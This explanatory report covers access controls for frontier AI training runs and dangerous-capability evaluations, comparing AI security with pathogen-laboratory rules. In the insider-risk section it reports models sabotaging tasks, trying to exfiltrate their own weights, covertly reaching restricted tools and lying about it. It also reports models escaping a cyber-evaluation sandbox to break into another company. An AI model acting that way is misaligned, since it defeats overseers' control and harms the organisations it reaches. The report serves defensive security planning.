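# Access control for high-risk AI training runs and dangerous-capability evaluations

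## What is protected, and from whom

A frontier AI model matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. The companies that build such models restrict who may start or change the computation that produces them, who may copy the result, and who may test it for dangerous abilities. Access control means these restrictions and the software, hardware and locked doors that enforce them. Most of the tools, such as passwords, permission lists and logs, have long been used in computer security, but the asset is less familiar. A thief can run a stolen model without the refusals and monitoring its developer added, and some of the abilities that developers now test for are relevant to biological weapons and attacks on computer networks.

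Public discussion of the subject is recent. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (July 2023) called for two-party control, under which nobody can act alone, over every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the policy research institute RAND, described the security needed to stop thieves with different capabilities from stealing a trained model. Two publications widened the subject in the summer of 2026. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argued that organisations must count a model with access to sensitive systems among the insiders they guard against. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework from trained models to know-how, with a parallel scale of insight security levels.

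### A training run from start to finish

A training run is the computation that produces or changes a model. Before it starts, a research team chooses an architecture (the structure of the network before it has learned anything), a training method and a body of data. At this stage the sensitive material is code, documents and the researchers' own knowledge. The most valuable part is algorithmic insight, meaning a technique or piece of design knowledge that materially improves AI systems. Both researchers and the engineers who make the code run efficiently have this insight. RAND points out that many people need to know the architecture to do their jobs, and that it is small enough for an engineer to memorise and take elsewhere. The data are easier to obtain from other sources, since developers scrape much of them from public sources or buy them from aggregators. But the teams who assemble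 the data can also alter them, and bad data can introduce unwanted behaviour into the finished model.

Engineers then start the job on a cluster of specialised chips. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of an earlier generation. The computation adjusts the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. At intervals, the software saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that the run can resume after a hardware failure. A checkpoint from late in the run is a working model or close to one. The infrastructure engineers who keep the job running and the researchers who measure its progress can typically access the storage that holds the checkpoints. A long run leaves many of these files, and RAND's list of theft routes includes stealing a less secure copy of something well guarded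 elsewhere.

RAND focused its report on the finished weights, which run to terabytes, because everything expensive has gone into them. Reproducing a model from scratch requires the chips, the data and the know-how, whereas a thief who has the weights needs only the architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough hardware to run the model. In 2024, RAND put the cost of running it at under half a cent for about every 750 words.

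Fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and reinforcement learning then teach the model to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. These are also training runs, but they are usually much cheaper, and more people can start them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) relays an account that some companies let staff fine-tune base models, which leaves derivative versions that are hard to track. Finally, the weights go to wherever people use the model: the company's internal tools, the public service, and sometimes a customer's own data centre, which puts them near the customer's staff as well.

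### A dangerous-capability evaluation from start to finish

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could carry out severe harm, such as a biological or cyber attack, or seriously help someone else do so. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), distinguishes dangerous capabilities from misalignment, which is a model's failure to behave as its makers intended. A misaligned model can be harmless, and a model that behaves as intended can still be dangerous in the hands of a malicious user.

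Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model would help someone without laboratory training to recover a live virus. The evaluators first specify the harmful outcome, the kind of person attempting it and the resources that person already has, because they want to measure how much more the model helps than existing tools do. Subject specialists, some of them perhaps contractors, then write the test questions and an answer key. Good questions focus on the steps where novices fail, so an attacker could also use the list to find out what they still have to learn.

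Next, engineers prepare the version of the model to be tested. The public version would refuse many of the questions, so its score would reflect its refusals more than its ability. Evaluators therefore use a reduced-refusal model, which declines fewer harmful requests. Stix and colleagues describe the extreme form, a "helpful-only" model that always complies, and say that companies experiment with such models as ordinary research practice while keeping them from the public. A reduced-refusal model is probably the most dangerous item in the whole process. It has the abilities of the released model but refuses few or no harmful requests, and a member of the evaluation or research staff could misuse it with just a login, without stealing it.

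When the test runs, a biology evaluation may use a script that submits questions, or volunteers working at computers. A cyber evaluation gives the model a terminal, tools and practice targets inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, so it also involves the engineers who build the sandbox. The isolation can fail, as it did in July 2026 when OpenAI's models got out of a cyber evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company.

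The test first produces a set of model answers, which specialists have to read and grade. CSIS reports a study in which people without expertise tried to write a protocol for recovering a virus. Those who had a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet. It is unclear how much that figure implies for real attacks, because a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on completing the multistage work. But a protocol-writing study still leaves feasible protocols in somebody's files, and a qualified grader has already separated them from the useless ones.

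Evaluation results are shared the most widely. They go to the safety team, the executives who decide on release, sometimes a government body, and in some form the public. A score alone does little harm, but a reader can learn from a detailed report which model is worth stealing and which step of an attack it helps with most. CSIS wants developers to disclose enough about methods and limitations for others to audit them, without publishing instructions that would enable misuse. Someone therefore has to decide who can read each paragraph of a report.

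### Using a model, changing it, knowing about it

People use "access to the model" to mean several different things, and access that is harmless in one sense can pose a serious risk in another.

Using a model means sending it a request and getting an answer. Nearly everyone at a developer does this, as do its customers, and they don't need to be able to read or copy the weights to do it. A restricted software interface can let people use the model without giving them access to the weights file, which is one reason RAND thinks weights are easier to protect than an architecture. How much harm a user can do through such an interface depends on which version of the model answers and whether anyone monitors the requests.

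Starting a training run, or tampering with the data or the weights, changes what a model will do for everyone afterwards. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, notes that an intruder may want to manipulate weights without stealing them, and also that a thief can copy weights unnoticed, leaving the original file untouched. Comparing the file with a good copy can in principle reveal tampering, but not theft. A model's behavior can also be changed without training, through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes each user's request. Whoever writes it shapes every answer. Stix and colleagues mention reports from 2025 that xAI's Grok 3 for a time carried an instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

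Knowledge about a model covers its design, the questions evaluators asked it and the results. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that some of the most valuable insights are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call. They add that a stolen weights file gives the thief a working capability at once, but only that model's, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief later trains, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

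In practice, someone can have one of these permissions without the others. A grader may have read a model's worst answers but be unable to send it requests, while a cluster engineer who doesn't know how the model scored may be able to overwrite a checkpoint. The main exception is having a copy of the weights, which lets the holder use the model unmonitored, retrain it and, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, work out some of the methods behind it.

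### Four sources of trouble

The obvious adversary is an outside thief. RAND catalogued 38 ways to steal model weights, ranging from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. Some of the equipment is cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. RAND counts one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. So few cases are weak evidence that the risk of theft is either high or low. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

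A malicious or coerced insider already has the access that an outsider must gain. Attackers can use bribery or extortion to recruit an existing employee, and an intelligence service can try to get its own candidate hired. Pistillo and colleagues take their examples of human insiders from government, including Robert Hanssen, the FBI official who passed counterintelligence information to a foreign state. The case of Terry Childs may be more instructive for an AI developer. Childs, the principal network engineer for San Francisco's telecommunications department, used his legitimate administrative access to the city's fibre-optic network to deny the city control over parts of it. The equivalent at an AI company would be an engineer who locks colleagues out of a training run, which protection against copying would not prevent.

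Carelessness is also an insider risk. The official US definition, quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, covers harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly". Careless employees should still be treated separately, because the threat of dismissal or prison may deter a spy but does little to stop someone who hasn't noticed their mistake. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues were very worried about staff accidentally revealing information in casual conversation or conference talks. They also judged that even the weakest attackers could use several methods, including exploiting exposed passwords or misconfigured systems and social engineering (tricking people into giving access). These methods succeed mainly because of the defender's failures. The judgments are the opinions of about twenty people, not measurements, but they suggest that the skill an outsider needs depends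 largely on how careless the defender is.

The last source is the model itself, acting through permissions that people gave it. Stix and colleagues sort these permissions into reading, writing and executing. A model that reviews a company's code can read its algorithmic secrets. A model that writes training code helps build its successor, and if it is also allowed to commit that code to the shared repository, the change can take effect with little or no human review. Pistillo and colleagues report that models in research settings have sabotaged tasks, tried to exfiltrate their own weights, covertly tried to access restricted tools and lied about what they had done.

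Pistillo and colleagues call the resulting risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that of human staff, which seems too strong. The people in their human examples damaged real institutions, whereas most of their model examples come from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and they concede that such behaviour may not appear in deployment. The Hugging Face break-in weakens that reassurance. A model can also cause a leak without any hidden aim. For example, an internal coding assistant with broad access may answer a question from an employee who was not supposed to see the material. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say security staff at frontier companies already worry about this.

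### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

Calling a system secure means little without specifying the attacker. RAND therefore divided attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, based on the people, time, money and prior access available to the attacker, and matched each class to a security level, SL1 to SL5. For example, a system is at SL3 if it can likely thwart OC3 operations. The dollar figures are maximum budgets for a single operation.

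| Class | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Example of an attacker | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | A hobbyist hacker | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure, no access | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | SL2 |
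| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one insider with far fewer resources | $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; or, for the insider, significant access | A disgruntled employee | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as intercepted communications | A foreign intelligence agency on a standard operation | SL4 |
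| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades | A leading cyber power pursuing one of its few top priorities | SL5 |

The levels are cumulative, and each comes with a list of suggested measures. The threat model for SL2 does not include insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company can therefore truthfully report SL2 without claiming to be protected against its own staff.

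The definitions are also weaker at the top of the scale. Systems at the first four levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart most of them, and RAND said in 2024 that achieving SL5 was not currently possible. Its experts agreed fairly well about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The scale is therefore a reasonable checklist at its lower levels but closer to a structured guess at its upper ones.

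The scale grades protection against the theft of weights, but not against an employee who asks a reduced-refusal model a harmful question or someone who corrupts a training run. RAND excluded the misuse of legitimate interfaces and the integrity of models from its scope.

RAND's classes also rate attackers by their staff and budget, and AI is changing how much attackers can do with the same resources. CSIS cites a May 2026 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months. If that continues, a lone attacker on an OC2 budget may soon be able to carry out attacks that RAND's experts expected only from OC3. The classes fit worst when the insider is a model. RAND assumed that insiders have plenty of access but comparatively little hacking skill, and a frontier model working inside its developer's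 network may have both the access and the skill.

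## How controls differ for physical and informational hazards

Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens have detailed rules about who may enter, what they may touch and how they account for it. These rules are a reasonable starting point for an AI developer, but they were designed for physical hazards, where the danger lies in a material object such as a pathogen sample. Much of what an AI developer wants to protect is an informational hazard, where the danger lies in knowledge. Some laboratory controls work for both kinds of hazard. Others depend on properties of matter that files and ideas don't have, so a developer who copies them will add a lot of paperwork without gaining much protection.

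### Biosafety levels

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) uses "biosafety" to mean preventing accidental harm from legitimate research and "biosecurity" to mean preventing deliberate or unauthorised acquisition and release. US laboratories follow separate rules for the two.

Biosafety levels deal with accidents. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and National Institutes of Health define them in *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, a set of guidelines for protecting workers and preventing exposures. The levels run from BSL-1 to BSL-4, and each adds working practices, containment equipment and building features to those of the level below. According to Lab Manager, a trade publication, a laboratory determines the level through a risk assessment, and the same organism can need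 different levels depending on the procedure, volume and concentration.

Staff at BSL-4 typically work in a dedicated building or a completely isolated area, which they enter through an airlock, according to *Biosafety Levels in the Laboratory*, a summary by the training vendor SafetySkills. They handle the biological agent in sealed cabinets or wear positive-pressure suits with their own air supply. Filters clean the outgoing air, staff decontaminate all material before it leaves, and the facility records everyone who enters or exits.

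Most BSL-4 equipment works the same way regardless of intent. A filter traps particles whether a technician spills a flask or smashes it on purpose, but it does not stop an authorised worker from walking out with a vial. Of the BSL-4 measures, only the entry restrictions and the records help much against theft.

### The select-agent rules

Separate US regulations on select agents and toxins address theft. Select agents are pathogens that the government considers a potentially severe threat to public health. The regulations, published in eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), implement a 2002 bioterrorism law. They are binding, whereas a laboratory only has to "consider" the BMBL when it writes its biosafety plan. The government can inspect a site without notice and fine violators.

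Nobody may possess, use or transfer a select agent without a certificate of registration, with some exemptions, such as for diagnostic laboratories that briefly hold a patient's specimen. A certificate covers one physical location, specific agents and specific activities, and lasts at most three years. A laboratory needs approval before it adds an agent or starts a new kind of work with one it already has.

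Each registered organisation must name a Responsible Official, who has the authority to act for it and is responsible for its compliance. The official must have a physical presence at the site; a telephone or video link is not enough. The official must also ensure that someone inspects every registered space each year and that the organisation corrects any deficiencies. An organisation that loses its official must tell the government immediately, and it can keep working with the agents only if it appoints another approved person.

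The government approves the official, and every individual with access, after a security risk assessment by the Attorney General. It must refuse people in certain categories set by statute, and it may refuse someone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of being an agent of a foreign power. Approval lasts at most three years. Access includes the ability to gain possession as well as possession itself, so someone who could open the freezer has access even if they never have. Cleaners and repair workers without approval need a continuous escort wherever they might reach a biological agent.

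The most dangerous agents, called Tier 1, include the Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and smallpox. Before giving someone access to them, the organisation must make its own assessment of the person's suitability in addition to the government's check. It must keep assessing the person afterwards, partly through self-reports and reports from colleagues. It also needs at least three security barriers. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm, or the barriers must delay an intruder until they do. Smallpox also requires tamper-evident storage, a fourth barrier and a Top Secret clearance for anyone with unescorted access.

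The record-keeping rules in eCFR are just as specific. For each agent in long-term storage, the laboratory must record its source, its location, the number of containers acquired, who took it out and who put it back. For toxins, it must also track the current amount, for example in milligrams or millilitres. It must log the name, date and time for every entry to an area containing agents, and explain any discrepancy in writing. It must carry out a full audit when a collection moves, when the scientist in charge of it arrives or leaves, or when something goes missing. The laboratory must report a theft immediately, even if it has already recovered the material.

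The select-agent rules lack two controls that come up often in discussions of AI security: a two-person rule and a fixed limit on how many people may hold access at once. A developer may have good reasons to adopt either one, but it can't cite these rules as precedent.

### What the laboratory rules depend on

Registration of select agents depends on their scarcity. Most people who want an agent have to get it from someone who already has it, so the government can monitor transfers. Both parties normally need a registration that covers the agent, a transfer authorisation lasts 30 days, and the recipient must report a package that is 48 hours overdue. Some agents also occur in nature, and the rules exempt them in their natural environment because nobody can register the soil or wild animals that carry them.

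Barriers and response times work because a thief has to travel to the object and carry it away. The 15-minute standard makes sense only because breaking through three barriers takes time.

An inventory can reveal a theft only if the stock no longer matches the record. This works well for toxins, because stealing 100 milligrams leaves the stock 100 milligrams short. It works less well for living agents, because they reproduce. An inventory of cultures will reveal a missing vial, but someone could take a trace from a vial and grow more elsewhere, and the inventory probably wouldn't show it. This is presumably why the rules require a count of containers for living agents, not a running total of their quantity. Security for these agents therefore depends more on vetting the people who can open the freezer.

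Destruction is the most dependable measure. A laboratory can inactivate an agent with a method it has validated by testing for surviving organisms. This ends the danger from that sample and exempts the material from the rules.

The select-agent list covers only physical materials. It includes DNA or RNA molecules that can produce an infectious select-agent virus, but not a text file recording the same sequence. Laboratories must limit staff to the agent-related files their roles require, but this requirement is part of a plan to safeguard the agent.

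### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) introduced the term "information hazard" for a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He excluded false information, though it can also be harmful. Several of his distinctions are useful for deciding what a control could achieve.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can develop without being given the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, and he adds that just showing something is possible can help others repeat it. An attention hazard arises when someone draws notice to an especially potent option, even one that is already public. Because there are countless ways to do harm, an adversary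 benefits from learning which ones experts worry about most.

A developer can restrict access to data, but it can protect an idea only until it releases a product that reveals the idea. Restricting access can also create an attention hazard. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the secret is valuable. He mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. Similarly, an evaluation team that visibly restricts one set of biology questions and leaves the others open shows everyone in the company where the interesting material is. This is a reason to restrict broad categories before anyone knows which items will turn out to be dangerous.

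Bostrom catalogued these harms but did not try to estimate how common or serious they are. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) applied the concept to the field with the most developed physical controls and concluded that those controls are poorly suited to information hazards. One of its cases is a 2001 experiment by Australian researchers seeking a way to control mouse populations. Their genetically modified mousepox virus killed mice that had been vaccinated against the ordinary virus, which raised the fear that someone could alter smallpox in the same way. Lewis and colleagues also report stories of other researchers throwing out their virus stocks after a surprising and potentially hazardous result. Throwing out the stock removes the physical hazard, but the researchers still know what they did.

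### Weights and insights

AI developers face both problems, and RAND's two reports divide roughly along this line. The 2024 report on model weights includes an SL2 measure that keeps weights on servers and off laptops and other local devices. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this measure alone eliminates entire categories of attack on staff equipment. They see no equivalent for algorithmic insights, whose complete isolation they call "extremely difficult, possibly even infeasible". Securing an insight in one form does not protect it in others, and the same insight may exist as code on a researcher's machine, a page in a shared document, a slide for executives and a memory in the heads of everyone who worked on it.

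Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. They conclude that insights lack a natural "size defense", which weights have because the files are large. This difference changes which attacks matter. A camera pointed at an office window can help someone steal weights, for instance by capturing a password, but the thief still has to complete other steps, whereas a photograph of a screen showing the key lines of a new training method is enough to steal the insight. Six of the 44 attack routes in the 2026 report are new and specific to insights, including former employees, looking over someone's shoulder and getting people to talk.

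Some insights can leak without theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use "observability" to mean how far outsiders can infer an insight from a system's behaviour. Their example is the concept of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They say competitors could easily notice and reverse-engineer this concept, which makes it a commercial example of what Bostrom calls an idea hazard. Permission lists cannot prevent this kind of leak, because outsiders can learn the idea without access to anything restricted.

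Model weights share properties with both physical materials and information. Like information, they can be copied perfectly, and copying them leaves nothing missing. But they are too large to memorise or read out over the telephone. They have to be stored on devices in known buildings, and they can only leave over a network or on a disk. Laboratory controls that depend on a material's bulk therefore work reasonably well for weights, but controls that depend on there being only one of something mostly fail.

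The table below compares the three cases. We assume the written method is a few pages describing a training technique or a laboratory procedure.

| Control | Pathogen sample | Model weights | Written method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locks | Strong: a thief must reach the freezer and get out again | Fairly strong while the weights stay on a few servers; every extra copy needs its own lock | Protect the document but not what its readers remember |
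| Inventory | Reveals a missing vial, though perhaps not a trace taken from a culture | Lists the known copies; copying leaves no gap | Lists documents and authorised readers, but not people who heard about it |
| Two-person rule | Guards the opening of the store and the removal of a vial | Guards export, alteration and deletion | Guards the opening of the document; afterwards each reader can repeat it alone |
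| Personnel cap | Limits who could take a sample; people who leave lose their access | Works similarly, provided people who leave have no copy | Limits current readers; former readers still know |
| Egress limit | Exit searches and parcel checks do this job | Can stretch a theft over days | Almost useless, because the file is tiny |
| Recall | Possible if the sample turns up before anyone has used or grown it | Recovers a device but cannot rule out further copies | Impossible once someone has read it |
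| Destruction | Tests can confirm that nothing viable remains | Removes known copies; no test can show that others do not exist | Removes the document only |

The entry for the personnel cap doesn't show that people who leave still know the method, a problem that grows with time. Suppose a developer lets at most 20 staff know a method at any one time, and replaces five of them each year. After four years the developer has never exceeded its cap, but 40 people know the method and half of them work somewhere else. The risk from a freezer depends almost entirely on how many people can open it today, while the risk from a method depends on everyone who has ever read it, for as long as they live and remember it.

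### Why a two-person rule cannot guard a memory

A two-person rule applies each time someone attempts the action it controls. If exporting a checkpoint from a training cluster requires two engineers' approval, an engineer who wants to steal one needs a partner for every attempt, even after an earlier export has succeeded. The rule protects the weights as long as the system enforces it and no administrator can bypass it.

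If the developer applies the same rule to a document that explains a training method, two researchers must open it together, but either can later describe it to a friend without a second approval. A computer system cannot stop them from remembering what they read. The rule may even make things slightly worse, since two people have now read the document when the task needed only one.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues nonetheless include dual-person access for highly sensitive insights in the benchmark for their fourth insight security level. This can help because a second person in the room can notice a colleague photographing the screen or opening documents unrelated to the day's work. A witness also makes it much harder to collect a hundred unfamiliar documents. The rule controls reading, so it helps against someone who doesn't yet have the knowledge. To protect against people who already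 have it, a developer must try to ensure that nobody needs to learn the whole method in the first place.

The distinction between physical and informational hazards also applies to evaluations. Requiring two people to start a test on a reduced-refusal model can stop one employee from using it alone, but both people can still remember any dangerous answer that appears on the screen. If the grader doesn't need the full text of an answer, hiding it is a better control.

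### How long a leak takes

An egress limit caps how fast data may leave a protected network. The minimum time for a file to leave is its size divided by the permitted speed, so the limit suits model weights, which are very large files, and little else.

If outbound transfers are limited to, for example, 10 megabytes a second, copying out a 2-terabyte weights file takes about 56 hours. That gives a security team more than two days to notice the unusual, sustained flow of data and cut it off. A thief left with only part of the file probably can't run the model. Copying out a 10-kilobyte written method at the same speed takes one thousandth of a second.

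Defenders can also calculate the limit they should set from the time they need. If they expect to take up to a week to detect a theft, the limit for the 2-terabyte file must be below about 3.3 megabytes a second. Delaying the theft of the 10-kilobyte method for one hour would require a limit under 3 bytes a second, which would make the network too slow for any work. Even then, an employee could read the method and walk out with it.

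In this example, 56 hours is an upper estimate of how long the limit would delay a thief copying the weights. A thief could first store each number in the file less precisely, a technique called quantisation, which shrinks the file but loses some quality. Shrinking it to a quarter of its size cuts the time to about 14 hours. The limit also has to apply to all outgoing traffic combined, because a thief could otherwise use several separately limited routes at once. The limit covers only the network, but two terabytes fit on a small portable drive, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list the removal of devices and storage among the attack routes. Weights therefore also need ordinary physical controls, such as searches, cages and an inventory of disks.

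### Does the biosafety analogy hold?

The comparison with laboratories works best when the thing being controlled is an activity. A biosafety level depends on what someone plans to do with an organism, and an AI developer can likewise set stricter conditions for removing a model's refusals than for running the finished product. The select-agent rules also require a laboratory to get specific approval for certain experiments, such as deliberately making an agent resistant to a drug where this could compromise control of the disease, so the control applies before the hazard exists. Lewis and colleagues recommend the same timing for hazardous information, because a public argument about whether to suppress a finished result draws attention to it. In their example from 2011, a virologist gave a conference talk about making H5N1 bird flu contagious between mammals, and a US advisory board recommended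 against publishing the papers. Advance approval is well suited to a frontier training run, which needs an expensive cluster at a known address, but not to a casual conversation between two researchers.

Vetting also carries over from physical to informational hazards, because a background check assesses the person and works much the same whether that person will have access to a vial or a file. The broad definition of access as the ability to gain possession carries over as well. A developer that counts only the staff who have downloaded a checkpoint, and not the administrators who could, is using a weaker definition than a pathogen laboratory must use.

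The analogy is weaker when it comes to the opponent, because a foreign intelligence agency might search for gaps in the defenses and a virus does not. RAND's security levels resemble biosafety levels in that both are numbered scales on which each level builds on the one below. But a laboratory chooses its level based on what could go wrong in a procedure, whereas RAND ranks systems by the strongest attacker they should stop. If an air filter passes its test this year, the laboratory can reasonably expect it to work next year with proper maintenance. A year without a known theft of model weights is much weaker evidence of security, because attackers may have improved or may already have a copy.

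Dangerous information is also harder to list than dangerous agents. The government can list agents by name, and an inspector can check a freezer against the list. Lewis and colleagues argue that no clear line separates dangerous biological information from the rest. Much of it helps both defenders and attackers, and its danger depends on who receives it. They observe that the same information can be hazardous in the hands of a rogue state but harmless in those of a would-be bioterrorist who lacks the money, equipment or skill to use it.

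Restricting information can also keep outside experts from checking a danger or working on countermeasures, a drawback that restricting samples doesn't always have. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence for safety. According to Lewis and colleagues, this severely limited the number of groups able to work on a countermeasure. When other laboratories received the bacterial strain, they found that an existing antitoxin worked, contrary to the original claims. The secrecy had delayed the discovery that the danger was smaller than it looked. A developer that hides an alarming evaluation result from all outside experts risks the same delay.

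Defenders of the analogy reply, among other things, that harmful knowledge must usually become something physical before it hurts anyone. Chan and colleagues describe DNA synthesis, the manufacture of DNA from a digital sequence, as a control point between computer design and the laboratory, and they judge that practical skill is still a substantial barrier for novices. If so, physical controls can catch some of what information controls let through. But Chan and colleagues also describe this control point as weakening, because machines for making DNA are spreading and suppliers' screening has relied heavily on similarity to known hazardous sequences, which AI-designed sequences may not resemble. They also report a dispute over practical skill. According to one analysis, others have overstated this barrier, and current models can guide a user through much of the work.

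That reply is far less helpful for cyber attacks. Lewis and colleagues contrast nuclear weapons, which only large state-like actors could build even with perfect knowledge, with a flaw in banking software that a single person could exploit. Someone who steals a method for attacking a computer network can use it without a freezer, a supplier or a laboratory. An AI developer should therefore be more willing to rely on later physical barriers for biological results than for cyber ones.

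The contrast between physical materials and information perhaps overstates how much control laboratories have. Pathogens copy themselves, and a stolen trace can become a large stock while the original vial stays in its rack, so laboratories that work with living agents have never been able to rely on counting alone. Their rules put great weight on choosing people, limiting places and approving activities in advance, which are the parts that an AI developer can most easily use. But a laboratory can kill a culture and test the remains, whereas attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from a model have proved less permanent. Chan and colleagues cite the genetic model Evo 2, whose developers left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers later fine-tuned it on data from 110 such viruses and recovered a modest ability to identify variants that evade immunity. Anyone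 who has the weights can try this, and the original developer cannot stop them.

A control can be useful without being permanent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that protecting insights is "not intractable" and note that some innovations confer an advantage for only weeks, while others may stay valuable for years. They cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer that keeps a training technique private for a year may have protected most of its value. Lewis and colleagues warn that dangerous biological information, by contrast, may become more hazardous over time if the technique it relies on gets much cheaper. A developer can therefore plan for its training secrets to leak eventually, but it should be much less willing to accept the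 eventual leak of a workable protocol for making a pathogen, which may be easier to use in ten years than it is today.

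## Deciding which runs and evaluations to restrict

A developer that put every experiment under its strictest controls would get little research done. Even selective restrictions are expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that tightening the company's research security had caused "great cost and delays". A developer therefore has to sort its planned work by how dangerous the result could be, mostly before anyone knows what the new model can do.

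### How to sort the work

Sorting runs and evaluations starts with a list of the assets involved, such as a training run's checkpoints and code or an evaluation's questions and model answers. The list should also include any tools, internal networks or internet access the model will have during the work, because even a run with a harmless purpose can give a capable model a way to escape.

The developer then forecasts what the model will be able to do. The forecast can draw on the starting model's scores, the gains from similar earlier runs, small trial runs and the planned amount of computation. Suppose the starting model scores 40 out of 100 on a cyber test, the developer has set its danger threshold at 60, and similar runs have added between 5 and 25 points. The new model will probably score between 45 and 65. It may well stay below the threshold, but the developer should prepare as though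 it will reach it.

A run that probably won't cross the threshold can still be worth restricting, because even a small chance of a large loss can justify the cost. If restrictions cost *C*, and a run that crossed the threshold without them would cause an average loss of *L*, then restrictions that work are worthwhile whenever the probability of crossing exceeds *C*/*L*. If they cost $5 million and the average loss is $500 million, any chance above 1% is enough. Nobody can estimate *L* well, since it averages many cases in which nothing goes wrong with a few disasters.

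The developer should write down a separate threshold for each kind of harm before the results arrive, because a team that has just spent tens of millions of dollars on a run will be tempted to interpret an inconvenient score leniently.

The level of restriction should depend on the activity as well as the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), evaluators test a version of the model that refuses fewer requests, using its most capable settings and the best available scaffolds (software that helps a model use tools and work in steps). An evaluation can therefore deserve tighter restrictions than ordinary use of the same model. Since August 2026, OpenAI has applied its strictest safeguards to all cyber-related workloads, whichever model they involve.

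Finally, the developer sets the events that force a new decision. Most of the following come from the *Preparedness Framework* or from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document from May 2026 that explains how the company meets its legal obligations:

- A checkpoint reaches a score that the developer fixed in advance as a warning.
- Further training materially changes what the model can do.
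- The model gets new tools or wider access to company systems, or more people can fine-tune it.
- Someone finds a better way to draw out the model's abilities.
- A serious incident occurs, at this developer or another.
- Six months pass, which is how often OpenAI decides whether to update its risk report on its most capable models.

### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI tracks three kinds of AI capability that could lead to severe harm and sets two thresholds for each. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

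| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cyber | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Finds unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and builds working exploits without human intervention, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a broad goal |
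| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by sustaining progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |

A model at the High level needs suitable security while OpenAI develops it, and it needs safeguards against severe harm before release. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

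A Critical model could cause a catastrophe while it is used only inside the company, where safeguards on the public product offer no protection. OpenAI lists its own infrastructure among the possible targets of a model with Critical cyber abilities, and warns that fully automated research could create new risks faster than its staff could identify them. A single misuse of a Critical biological model could kill millions, so one employee with access might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

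OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Specifying controls is easier than building them, although a separate rule requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. The published framework contains no Critical standard. Its appendix lists security practices for High models, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical.

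Under the High practices, staff get access according to their job and need-to-know, the company audits that access regularly, and employees must use multi-factor authentication and managed devices. Changes to critical infrastructure should have approval from more than one person. But the framework says only that access to a High model "may require additional approvals". It sets no personnel cap, does not specify who may start a run, and has no separate access rule for reduced-refusal models.

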